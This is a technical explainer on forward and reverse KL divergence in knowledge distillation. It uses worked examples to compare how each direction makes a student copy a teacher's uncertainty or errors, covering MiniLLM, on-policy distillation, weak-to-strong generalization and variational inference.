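# Forward and reverse divergence in distillation: does the student copy its teacher's uncertainty or its errors?

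## Teachers, students and the two directions of divergence

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. For each input, the student learns to give the possible answers the same probabilities as the teacher does, without copying the teacher's internal parameters. Engineers mostly use distillation to replace a large, expensive model with a small one, in which case the teacher is the more capable of the two. In weak-to-strong generalization, some researchers instead use a teacher that is less capable than its student, and so often wrong, to label the training data, hoping that the student will end up better than the teacher.

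Training a student requires measuring how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives a different number from teacher to student than from student to teacher. Researchers disagree about how the direction of measurement affects the student when the teacher makes mistakes. Some hope the right choice lets the student avoid copying those mistakes, while others worry that it only stops the student from reproducing the teacher's uncertainty.

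### What a soft label carries

An ordinary training label gives only one answer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained students on the teacher's whole probability distribution, which they called soft targets. They argued that much of what a model has learned is in the small probabilities. A model might give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Similarly, one handwritten 2 may get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another gets the reverse, so the soft targets show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

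Probabilities that small barely affect the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the "temperature" while training the student. They divided both networks' raw scores (logits) by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distributions. On the digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets.

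That teacher was nearly always right, but the method doesn't compare the teacher's probabilities with the truth unless someone adds true labels. Hinton and colleagues added them where they could, in a second term of the objective. People usually resort to a weak teacher because they have no such labels.

A teacher might assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to a question's three possible answers, A, B and C. If B is right, the teacher's first choice is wrong, but its uncertainty between A and B is still useful. If it had instead put 0.98 on A, it would have made a confident mistake. The student receives both the teacher's useful uncertainty and its errors through the same three probabilities.

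### The formulas, on one small example

Write p for the teacher's distribution and q for the student's. The two directions are

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

Forward and reverse KL divergence both average the logarithm of a ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities. Forward KL weights the average by the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL by the student's, which explains nearly all the other differences between them.

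Each divergence can be written as a cross-entropy minus an entropy. Entropy, H(q) = −Σ q log q, measures how spread out a distribution is, and so how uncertain a model is. Forward KL equals −Σ p log q − H(p). Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, H(p), so minimising forward KL is the same as ordinary cross-entropy training on the teacher's probabilities, which is what Hinton and colleagues did. Reverse KL equals −Σ q log p − H(q), where H(q) is the student's entropy. Minimising the first term, the reverse cross-entropy, would by itself drive the student to put all its probability on the teacher's top answer, but the entropy term favours spreading that probability out.

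Now let two students try to match the teacher above. One is narrow and has almost dropped B. The other is broad and spreads its probability over all three answers. With natural logarithms:

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL | α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Broad student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

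The broad student is closer to the teacher under forward KL, and the narrow student is closer under reverse KL. The narrow student's forward penalty comes from B, where the term is 0.39 × log(0.39/0.01), or 1.43 before a small offset at A. The broad student's reverse penalty comes from C, where 0.30 × log(0.30/0.01) contributes 1.02. Both students still give A the highest probability, so if A is wrong, neither has corrected the teacher's error. They differ in how much of the teacher's uncertainty they kept and how much they added.

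The last column belongs to a family that runs between the two directions. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, uses the alpha-divergence, which for ordinary probabilities reads

D_α = (1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1−α)).

As α goes to 1, the α-divergence becomes forward KL. If α = 1 − ε for a small ε, each term p(q/p)^ε is roughly p + εp log(q/p), so the terms sum to about 1 − ε KL(p‖q). Subtracting this sum from 1 and dividing by α(1−α), which is about ε, leaves KL(p‖q). The same steps give reverse KL as α goes to 0. Setting α = ½ gives the Hellinger distance, and α = 2 gives the chi-squared distance. Replacing α with 1 − α swaps teacher and student.

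Both directions of KL belong to a wider class, the f-divergences, Σ q f(p/q), where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives forward KL and f(t) = −log t gives reverse KL. (Some papers put the student first, which swaps the two functions.) The class also contains the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, popular in language model work, which measures how far teacher and student each lie from a mixture of the two. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) point out in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that, unlike either direction of KL, it stays bounded even when the two distributions have no answer in common.

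### Where each formula becomes infinite

If the teacher gives an answer some probability p and the student's probability q for it shrinks to zero, that answer's term in the forward KL, p log(p/q), grows without limit. A student trained this way therefore has to give some probability to every answer that the teacher does, which is why the literature calls forward KL mass-covering. If p shrinks to zero and q does not, the term vanishes, and the student is penalized only indirectly, through the probability it has taken away from other answers.

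In reverse KL, the term q log(q/p) instead grows without bound as the teacher's probability p for an answer approaches zero while the student's probability q stays fixed. The term vanishes as q approaches zero, even if p is high. Reverse KL is therefore zero-forcing, meaning that the student must give zero probability wherever the teacher does to keep the divergence finite. Many papers call it mode-seeking, because a student that can miss some of the teacher's peaks (its modes) but is penalized for putting probability between them tends to settle on one peak.

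In Minka's formulation, giving an answer zero probability adds a penalty of p/(1−α), where p is the teacher's probability for that answer. For answer B in the example, the penalty is 0.39 under reverse KL (α = 0) and 0.78 at α = ½, and it grows without bound as α approaches 1. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the divergence stays finite even if one distribution gives zero probability to an answer the other allows. Minimizing it tends to cover several peaks but neglect those far from the main mass.

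Real models compute probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs an exact zero, so in practice both divergences are finite but can be large. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in ten. That answer adds about 1.15 to the reverse divergence and about −0.00001 to the forward divergence.

Zero-forcing keeps the student away from outputs the teacher has excluded, which is good only where the teacher is right to exclude them. When the teacher is confidently wrong, it assigns near-zero probability to the correct answer, and reverse KL then heavily penalizes the student for moving probability there.

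### One bell curve, two peaks

Almost every account of the two directions illustrates them with a teacher curve that has two peaks and a student that must fit it with a single bell curve (a Gaussian). Under forward KL, the student stretches across both peaks and puts much of its mass in the valley between them. Under reverse KL, it covers one peak and misses the other. In Minka's version, one peak is tall and narrow and the other short and wide, and strongly zero-forcing members of the alpha family place the Gaussian on the peak with more total mass, even if it is the lower one. Agarwal and colleagues use the picture for language models, as does *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which did much to popularise reverse KL in that field.

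The student in the picture is a single bell curve, so it cannot match a teacher with two peaks under any objective. The choice of divergence only determines how it fails. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, object that the picture depends on a single-peaked student and continuous distributions, and that language models have neither. A language model outputs probabilities over a finite vocabulary, with as many peaks as training requires.

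Half of this objection holds. The two directions give different results because the student is too simple, but continuity does not matter, as another of Minka's examples, a discrete one, shows. Suppose a teacher answers two yes-or-no questions and always gives both the same answer, "no" a quarter of the time and "yes" three quarters, while the student can only answer them independently of each other. Forward KL gives a student that gets each question's odds right but puts 3/8 of its probability on mixed answers, which the teacher never gives. Reverse KL gives a student that always answers "yes" to both.

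Whether a student language model is too simple to match its teacher depends on whether we compare single next-word distributions or whole responses. For the next word after a given piece of text, a softmax can represent any distribution with no exact zeros. Over whole responses, Gu and colleagues argue, the teacher's distribution has far more modes than a small student can express. The toy model in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) fits this situation better than the bell curve does. Its student uses one weight matrix for many contexts, by default 2,048, with a vocabulary of 64. The matrix's 8,192 weights could fit the distribution for any one context, but not all 2,048 at once, because together those distributions have about 129,000 free probabilities.

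### The optimum that every divergence shares

If the student can match the teacher exactly, the choice of divergence does not change where training should end. Both KL directions and the alpha divergences are zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Wu and colleagues check that the gradients are zero only when the student's distribution q equals the teacher's distribution p. The forward KL gradient on the student's logit for answer j is q_j − p_j, which is zero only if the two probabilities agree. The reverse KL gradient is q_j (log(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p)). This is zero for every answer only if log(q_j/p_j) is the same for all of them, which makes q a constant multiple of p. Since both sum to one, the constant is 1. In toy runs of 200 epochs (passes over the data), students trained in either direction reached the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape. Zucchet and Linderman add that the two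 gradients agree to first order near this optimum. Being near it requires a small log ratio on every token, including rare ones, which a low average KL does not guarantee.

At the shared optimum, the student matches the teacher's probabilities exactly, whether the teacher gave 0.60 and 0.39 to two answers or 0.98 to a wrong one. A divergence can't be used to distinguish an error from a well-founded belief, because its formula depends only on p and q, not on which answer is correct.

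So if a student drops its teacher's errors, it does so because something kept it from the shared optimum, which few real students reach. The student may be too limited to represent the teacher's answer. It may also have to treat different inputs alike. If a teacher mislabels one truck in twenty, and the student's features cannot separate that truck from the others, the student must give all twenty the same answer, and the nineteen correct labels outweigh the wrong one. Training may stop early, as it normally does with language models. The student's initial probabilities also matter, especially under reverse KL, whose gradient contains the factor q_j and is therefore tiny for any answer the student hardly ever gives. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) stresses that the two objectives behave quite differently during training when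 vocabularies are very large and students are much smaller than their teachers.

### Who writes the training text

With images, the inputs already exist. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, so distillation needs a source of text, which can be the teacher, a fixed dataset or the student. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. Agarwal and colleagues argued for this method because a student trained only on text from other sources never encounters the contexts that its own mistakes create. Their method lets the divergence and the share of student-generated text be chosen separately, and its basic on-policy version uses forward KL.

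The direction of the KL and the source of the text become linked when a method starts from a divergence between whole responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. As Zucchet and Linderman show, the KL between two distributions over responses is therefore a sum of next-token KLs, averaged over text sampled from the first distribution. Putting the student first gives reverse KL on student-generated text, and putting the teacher first gives forward KL on teacher-generated text.

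Gu and colleagues took this route, but they changed the direction of divergence and the source of the text together, so reverse KL may not be responsible for the gains they report over standard distillation. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs a cleaner test by training with each direction on student-written text, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps.

### Four positions

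Gu and colleagues hold that reverse KL suits a small student because it uses the student's limited capacity on the teacher's main modes and keeps the student from generating text that the teacher would almost never write. The argument for forward KL is that it preserves the teacher's uncertainty, whereas reverse KL "ignores teacher modes that the student does not visit" (*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 2026). *ABKD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) look for a better option between these extremes, and *KDFP* reports its best results with a target mixed from 75% teacher and 25% student. Wu and colleagues hold that direction affects which parts of the teacher's distribution a student learns first, and how fast, but not the end point.

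## The case for reverse divergence in distillation

The case for reverse KL in language models first concerned small students learning from good teachers. Gu and colleagues accept that forward KL works well for classification, where a student can represent the teacher's probabilities for all of the few possible answers. But a small student cannot express all of the teacher's modes in open-ended text, and they argue that forward KL then makes it give "unreasonably high probabilities to the void regions", where the teacher assigns almost no probability. Under reverse KL, the student instead "avoids learning too many long-tail variants".

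Stray probability matters so much in long texts because the risk of a wrong token accumulates with every step. Suppose 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would be wrong at a given point. The teacher gives each a probability of one in a billion, and the student gives each one in a million, so the student's wrong tokens have a total probability of 5%. If the same happens at every step and the student samples tokens according to their probabilities, it has only a 0.6% chance of writing 100 tokens without a wrong one. Yet the forward KL at each step is only about 0.05, compared with about 0.30 for the reverse KL, because forward KL gives almost no weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability.

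Kim and Baek (2026) take the capacity argument further in *Explain in Your Own Words*, writing that a student with limited capacity "can be overwhelmed" by having to match its teacher at every token. In their method, the teacher ranks tokens that the student proposes, and the student is trained to match the teacher directly mainly at tokens where the student is unsure and the teacher is confident.

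### Training on whole responses

MiniLLM, the method that Gu and colleagues developed, minimises reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses. There are far too many possible responses to add up, so the method estimates the gradient from samples, using the policy-gradient technique from reinforcement learning. The student writes a response, and each token y_t in it receives a score

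r_t = log p(y_t | text so far) − log q(y_t | text so far),

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Since a token also affects everything that comes after it, the method adds up the scores from that token to the end of the response, R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T. The gradient of the objective is then the average over sampled responses of −Σ (R_t − 1) ∇ log q(y_t | text so far). Following it downhill makes tokens with high totals more likely.

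This estimate worked badly on its own, so Gu and colleagues stabilised it in several ways. To reduce noise, they compute the average of r_t over all possible next tokens exactly, which requires only the two models' probabilities, and use sampling only to estimate the effect on later tokens. Small students also learned to write degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. To counter this, they draw each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, then reweight the gradient to correct for the teacher's share. A full correction would multiply the ratios for every token so far, which is very noisy, so they approximate it with the current token's ratio alone.

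The remaining problem was that students drifted towards empty responses. The average of r_t is minus the KL divergence at that step, so it is never positive, and longer responses tend to have lower totals. Gu and colleagues stopped this drift by dividing the total for later tokens by the number of those tokens.

They tested the devices on a student with 125 million parameters, using Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The full method scored 24.6 on their main test set. Without the exact calculation it scored 23.7, without teacher mixing 20.4, and without the length correction 14.7. Without these devices, reverse KL still fell during training, but minimizing it led the students to write repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher wrongly assigned high probability.

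For their main comparison, Gu and colleagues trained students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 instructions with human-written responses. The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning and forward KL, both on those responses, and fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. GPT-4 graded the students' answers, and each student's score is its total grade as a percentage of the reference answers' total. A 1.3-billion-parameter student made one of the largest gains, scoring 60.7 on the main test set, against 52.7 with forward KL and 70.3 for its teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student gained less, scoring 76.4 against 73.7.

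MiniLLM did not outperform forward KL in every test. When the teacher was instead the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, a 760-million-parameter student trained with MiniLLM had a Rouge-L score of 25.8 on the main test set, compared with 26.7 for forward KL, although GPT-4 preferred MiniLLM's answers. On prompts whose reference answers had five tokens or fewer, the two directions performed about equally. Gu and colleagues suggest that the student can cover most of the teacher's modes when there are so few possible answers. That fits their capacity argument, but it means they offer no reason to expect reverse KL to do better on short-answer questions, which researchers often use to study weak teachers.

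The students in these tests also sampled tokens from their own probabilities, without favouring the most likely ones. That setting suits reverse KL well, because probability on bad tokens does the most damage there.

One result counts against the worry that reverse KL only makes a student lose its teacher's uncertainty. Gu and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On SST2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the error was 0.099 for MiniLLM, the student trained with reverse KL, 0.191 for the forward-KL student and 0.025 for the teacher. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the errors were 0.502, 0.682 and 0.356. MiniLLM was also more accurate than the forward-KL student on both tests. However, its training included an extra loss on general text, which Gu and colleagues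 found helps preserve accuracy on these two tests, and they describe no such loss for the forward-KL student. MiniLLM's better calibration may therefore be partly due to the extra loss.

### Comparing divergences on the same text

MiniLLM's gains could come from the direction of the divergence or the source of the text. Agarwal and colleagues' generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) varies the two separately. At each training step, GKD uses either the student's own responses or responses from a fixed dataset, selected at random with a set probability. It measures the chosen divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions at every position, then updates the student to reduce the average.

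GKD's gradient leaves out how a change in the student would alter the text it writes. With reverse KL on student-written text, GKD uses only the part of MiniLLM's gradient that Gu and colleagues compute exactly. Agarwal and colleagues consider this approach simpler and more stable than MiniLLM's, which they note needs "stabilizing tricks".

Their teacher had about 3 billion parameters and their students between 77 and 800 million. Besides the two directions of KL, they tried the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD(β), whose gradients resemble those of forward KL when β is near 0 and those of reverse KL when β is near 1. Results with student-written text depended on the task and on how the trained student chose its tokens:

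| Task | How the student chose tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following varied instructions | Most likely token | Reverse KL much better than forward KL |
| Summarising news articles | At random, by probability | Reverse KL and JSD(0.9) best, forward KL poor |
| Summarising news articles | Most likely token | Small differences |
| English-German translation | Search for a likely sentence | JSD better than either KL |
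| Grade-school maths | Most likely token | Forward and reverse KL both did well |

The summarisation results support the argument about stray probability. Students trained with forward KL did badly when they could pick unlikely tokens, but about as well as the other students when they always picked the most likely one. In the runs with random choice, Agarwal and colleagues had sharpened the teacher's distribution until it had almost no tail, so small probabilities copied from the teacher are unlikely to explain the poor summaries. More likely, the students failed to make bad tokens' probabilities low enough.

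Stray probability on unlikely tokens can't explain reverse KL's advantage in instruction following, because the student always chose its most likely token in that task. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reverse KL helped the student focus on an instruction's main intent, but they did not test this.

Agarwal and colleagues obtained GKD's best-known results with forward KL on summarisation and maths and JSD(0.1) on translation, not with reverse KL. GKD's gains over the initial student were 2.1 times those of earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on maths. All three results used student-written text, which generally beat a fixed dataset whatever the divergence.

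A smaller study tried reverse KL on a fixed body of text. Shi, Matusevych and Nissim (2024), in *Choosy Babies Need One Coach*, trained students of 58 million parameters for the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on small, child-appropriate datasets. They used two versions of the contest's data and either one teacher or two. Their average scores over four groups of language tests were:

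| Data | Teachers | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse KL with further techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| 2023 | 2 | 60.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| 2024 | 1 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| 2024 | 2 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 61.3 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that reverse KL did as well or better on most tasks, and that it works best with a single teacher, since two teachers may have conflicting modes. But on average scores, each direction won two of the four settings, and the best model used forward KL. The comparison is also confounded, because the reverse-KL students were trained to match a blend of the teacher's outputs and their own, while the forward-KL students were trained to match the teacher's alone. The differences are small and inconsistent, so the study gives little reason to prefer either direction on fixed text.

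### How reverse KL became the usual token score

Despite these mixed results, reverse KL has become the standard choice for on-policy distillation, partly because it is convenient. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a recipe that changes about one line of some existing reinforcement learning code. The student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability of each token in it, and log p − log q becomes that token's reward. A single token sampled by the student gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, because reverse KL is an average over the student's choices. Forward KL is an average over the teacher's choices, so estimating it from the student's tokens would require more information from the teacher or some reweighting.

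Thinking Machines Lab says it chose reverse KL "for simplicity". It also simplified MiniLLM's scoring by rewarding each token only for its own score and ignoring its effect on later tokens. Before training with reverse KL, its students train on text generated by a teacher model. This amounts to forward KL and makes them more likely to produce the kinds of tokens a teacher would use. Reverse KL then selects among options that the student already has some chance of producing.

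On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, the company's student rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company also cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. Their student started at 55.0% and reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. These results compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning and with training on other models' text, so they support having a teacher score each token of the student's text. They don't show that reverse KL would beat forward KL on that text.

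Thinking Machines Lab also calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But the teacher can also assign high probability to bad output, as it did to the meaningless strings in the MiniLLM experiments.

The company's own illustration shows a milder form of the problem. A student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. A token's score depends on the probability the teacher assigns it given the preceding text, so a wrong answer can score well even when the teacher could have solved the problem correctly.

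Fu, Huang and colleagues list Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as part of a broader move towards training on text that the student writes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) states that this method "typically uses reverse KL", and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) includes reverse KL in its definition of on-policy distillation.

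Many implementations also save computation by comparing probabilities only for the tokens that the student ranks highest. Both that paper and *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) use the top 16. The latter points out that training then never directly raises the probability of a token the teacher favors outside this group. This holds whether the token is a good choice or a bad one.

### From small students to weak teachers

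The capacity argument does not apply to weak teachers, because their students are the more capable models. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore give a different reason for using reverse KL in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They agree with Hinton and colleagues that a good teacher's small probabilities are useful, but say that a weak teacher's are often noise, and that forward KL makes the student learn this noise along with everything else. Reverse KL lets the student focus on the predictions the teacher is confident about and give less weight to the rest.

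This argument concerns a different part of the distribution from the similar argument for MiniLLM. Gu and colleagues worry about probability that the student adds where the teacher has almost none, while Yao and colleagues worry about small probabilities that the teacher assigns and the student copies. Evidence that reverse KL keeps a small student from generating text to which its teacher assigns almost no probability therefore doesn't show that it filters out a weak teacher's noise.

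Yao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that holds under some strong assumptions. They also report experiments in which reverse KL produced more accurate students than forward KL in all 12 settings with GPT-2 models. In these experiments, a model predicts which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer, so the teacher has no long tail of unlikely answers. If the teacher gives one response a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, a student that disregards the 0.1 becomes more confident in the teacher's choice but still picks the same response. Ignoring the less likely response therefore can't by itself explain the higher accuracy.

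The argument also depends on the teacher's errors being mostly in its low probabilities. Yao and colleagues write that "we can trust its decisions for major classes", meaning the answers it rates as likely, because the weak teacher was trained on correct labels. This may be reasonable on average, but it fails for confident mistakes, which are the ones most worth removing. If a teacher gives 0.98 to a wrong answer, the argument implies that the student should trust that answer and ignore the correct one, which is in the tail.

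Kim and Baek's method has the same limitation, because it relies most on the teacher where the teacher is confident and the student is not. If a weak teacher is confidently wrong about something the student is rightly unsure about, the method gives the error extra weight.

Some researchers have looked for information beyond the teacher's raw probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues noted that distillation alone might not make summaries more faithful to their source documents, because even large models invent facts. They added a reward from a separate model that checked whether the document supported the summary, and their students then wrote more factually consistent summaries than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student learns from the difference between a weak teacher and the same model before reinforcement learning. The theory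 is that a model can learn something useful in training and still be weaker than its student overall.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own approach. Their analysis mostly assumes that the weak teacher is fairly reliable, and they warn that with noisier supervision "reverse KL's mode-seeking nature may amplify extreme noise". They say it may also amplify a weak teacher's biases, which is a particular concern where fairness is critical. A biased teacher can be consistently confident in its biased answers, and reverse KL encourages the student to keep the teacher's confident predictions.

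## The case for forward divergence and keeping the teacher's uncertainty

Supporters of forward KL regard a weak teacher's small probabilities as information, while Yao and colleagues regard them as mostly noise. A student that assigns 0.98 to an answer its teacher gave 0.60 may be right just as often as the teacher, but you can no longer tell from its probabilities which answers need checking.

Much of the theory behind this view comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics whose methods normally minimise reverse KL. Its practitioners have studied the resulting errors closely.

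### Two hills and one altimeter

Bayesian statisticians describe their knowledge of unknown quantities with a probability distribution called the posterior, which combines their prior assumptions with the data. The posterior is often too complicated to work with, so in variational inference they approximate it with a simpler distribution. The posterior p corresponds to the teacher and the simpler distribution q to the student. Statisticians use reverse KL mainly because it is practical. It is an average over q, which they can easily sample from, whereas forward KL is an average over p, which they could not compute without the approximation.

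Suppose a surveyor measures two hills with the same badly calibrated altimeter. Call the errors in the two heights z₁ and z₂. The posterior for them is Gaussian, and each error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because most of the error comes from the shared instrument, their correlation is 0.9. The surveyor therefore knows the difference between the heights fairly well, but is unsure of either height. The logarithm of the posterior is

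log p = −(z₁² − 1.8z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.38 + constant,

where 0.38 is 2 × (1 − 0.9²).

The most common simplification is a factorised distribution, which treats the unknowns as independent. Let q be two independent Gaussians. In both directions of KL, the best q has the correct means and, by symmetry, equal variances. We only need to find their shared value, s.

Reverse KL is the average of −log p under q, minus the entropy of q. Under q, z₁² and z₂² both average s, and z₁z₂ averages zero because the two are independent. The first part is therefore 2s/0.38, or s/0.19. The entropy of q is log s plus a constant, so

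KL(q‖p) = s/0.19 − log s + constant.

The slope of this function is 1/0.19 − 1/s, which is zero at s = 0.19.

Forward KL is the average of −log q under p, plus a constant. For each variable, −log q is ½ log s + z²/(2s) plus a constant, and z² averages 1 under p. Adding the two variables together gives

KL(p‖q) = log s + 1/s + constant.

Here the slope is 1/s − 1/s², which is zero at s = 1.

The correlation drops out of the forward calculation because log q has no term containing both variables, but it determines the answer in the reverse calculation. The posterior is a long, thin diagonal ridge. A factorised q cannot align with the diagonal, so it has to be narrow in every direction to avoid placing much probability outside the ridge. The resulting variance of 0.19 is what z₁ would have if the surveyor knew z₂ exactly. The 95% intervals from the reverse-KL fit would contain the true height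 only about 61% of the time.

Forward KL gets the variance of each height right, but neither fit is right about the two heights together:

| | Posterior | Reverse-KL fit | Forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each height | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of the average height | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Entropy compared with the posterior | 0 | −0.83 | +0.83 |

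The reverse-KL fit has far too little uncertainty about the average height. The forward-KL fit gives too much probability to large differences between the hills, which the posterior almost rules out. Gu and colleagues raised the same objection to forward KL in small language models, where the student gives too much probability to outputs that have almost none under the teacher. The reverse-KL fit's total entropy is too low by the same amount that the forward-KL fit's is too high.

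### When reverse KL understates uncertainty

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the pattern holds for factorised fits to any Gaussian with correlated variables. Forward KL gives each variable its correct variance. Reverse KL never overstates a variable's variance, understates at least one, and always understates the total entropy. (They call KL(p‖q) "reverse" KL, but this report calls it forward KL.) Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, had already published the solution for reverse KL.

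However, variance and entropy can rank the two fits differently. Suppose there are 64 variables instead of two, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. By Margossian and Saul's formulas, the reverse-KL fit gives each variable a variance of only 0.10, yet it understates the entropy by just 0.04 per variable, compared with 0.42 in the case of the two hills. Shrinking the variances lowers the entropy of q, while ignoring the correlations raises it, and with many variables the two effects almost cancel. The forward-KL fit still has all the variances right, but it overstates the entropy by 1.10 per variable. Forward KL is therefore better for finding how uncertain each variable is, but reverse KL gives a much better estimate of the total entropy.

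Outside the Gaussian case, the rule is only a tendency. Margossian and Saul fitted factorised Gaussians to the posteriors of five applied models and compared the variances with estimates from long simulations. Some individual variances were too large, but the average was too small in every model. The loss of entropy was modest, at most about 0.17 per variable in any of the five.

They also tried an artificial target with two widely separated peaks. The fit collapsed onto one peak, and the limit on the lost entropy was about 1.5 per variable. With such a target, reverse KL can understate the variance by any amount, because moving the peaks further apart increases the true variance without widening the fit. When peaks overlap heavily, the reverse-KL fit can instead have more entropy than the target, as Turner and Sahani found for a mixture of Gaussians.

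The usual description of reverse KL, that it settles on a single peak, therefore holds only when the peaks are far apart. Minka describes a plateau made of 100 identical bell curves in a row, which strongly zero-forcing divergences fit with a curve only as wide as one of the hundred. Reverse KL narrows the fit much less. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1 and they are spaced 1 apart, the plateau has a standard deviation of about 29. The best reverse-KL fit has a standard deviation of about 17, which is too narrow but still much wider than a single curve.

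Minka also tested how the choice of divergence affects predictions. He generated 210 random mixtures of two Gaussians and fitted a single Gaussian to each, using many divergences from the alpha family. He compared the probability above zero in each mixture with that in its fit, which is what matters when a model has to choose between two classes. Forward KL gave the smallest average error. Divergences towards the reverse end did badly because their fits tended to put all the probability on one side of zero.

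He doesn't recommend forward KL for everything, though. If q can fit p well, the choice hardly matters. If q fits very poorly, he considers a divergence that models one peak properly safer. One example is a model that sorts data into unlabelled groups. Swapping the names of two groups doesn't change the grouping, but it gives the posterior a mirror-image peak, and a forward-KL fit wastes capacity covering both.

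Reverse-KL fits are narrow, which can be dangerous when people act on a model's uncertainty estimates. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, warn that these fits can severely underestimate uncertainty, and use other members of the alpha-divergence family to reduce the underestimation.

### When the target is itself wrong

In variational inference, the posterior's spread is exactly how uncertain the statistician should be, given the model and the data, so any spread that the approximation q loses is an error. In distillation, however, the teacher's distribution is only an estimate of the truth, and a weak teacher's estimate may be a bad one.

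In the earlier example, the teacher gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the narrow student gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Log loss, a common score for such predictions, is the average of −log of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. If the teacher is well calibrated, then over many questions like this one, A is right 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. A student that copies the teacher then has a log loss of 0.72, and the narrow student has one of 1.85. The difference, 1.13, is exactly the forward KL from the teacher to the narrow student. In general, when a teacher's probabilities are correct, forward KL is the extra log loss a student gets by departing from them.

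Now suppose the teacher is too cautious, and A is actually right 95% of the time, B 4% and C 1%. The student that copies the teacher has a log loss of 0.57, while the narrow student has a log loss of 0.25, so the narrow student is now the better predictor. Its forward KL is still 1.13, because the formula doesn't include the true frequencies. If C stays at 1%, the narrow student predicts better whenever A is right more than about 87% of the time.

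The argument from variational inference therefore applies to a roughly calibrated teacher, but not to one that is much too cautious. It also helps little with confident mistakes, where the teacher has almost no uncertainty for the student to preserve. Reverse KL doesn't fix them either, since both directions have the same optimum.

Weak teachers also raise a problem that variational inference doesn't have. A teacher may spread its probability over several answers because they are all good, or because it hasn't learned which one is right. Many words could follow "She opened the", and the student should keep that variety. But if a weak teacher gives Sydney a probability of 0.39 as the capital of Australia, a student that has already learned the answer is Canberra gains nothing by moving probability away from it. Forward KL pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities in both cases.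 Making the student more certain everywhere would improve its answer about the capital, but it would also reduce the variety of words it predicts after "She opened the". To treat the two cases differently, training has to use something besides the teacher's probabilities, such as true labels or what the student has already learned.

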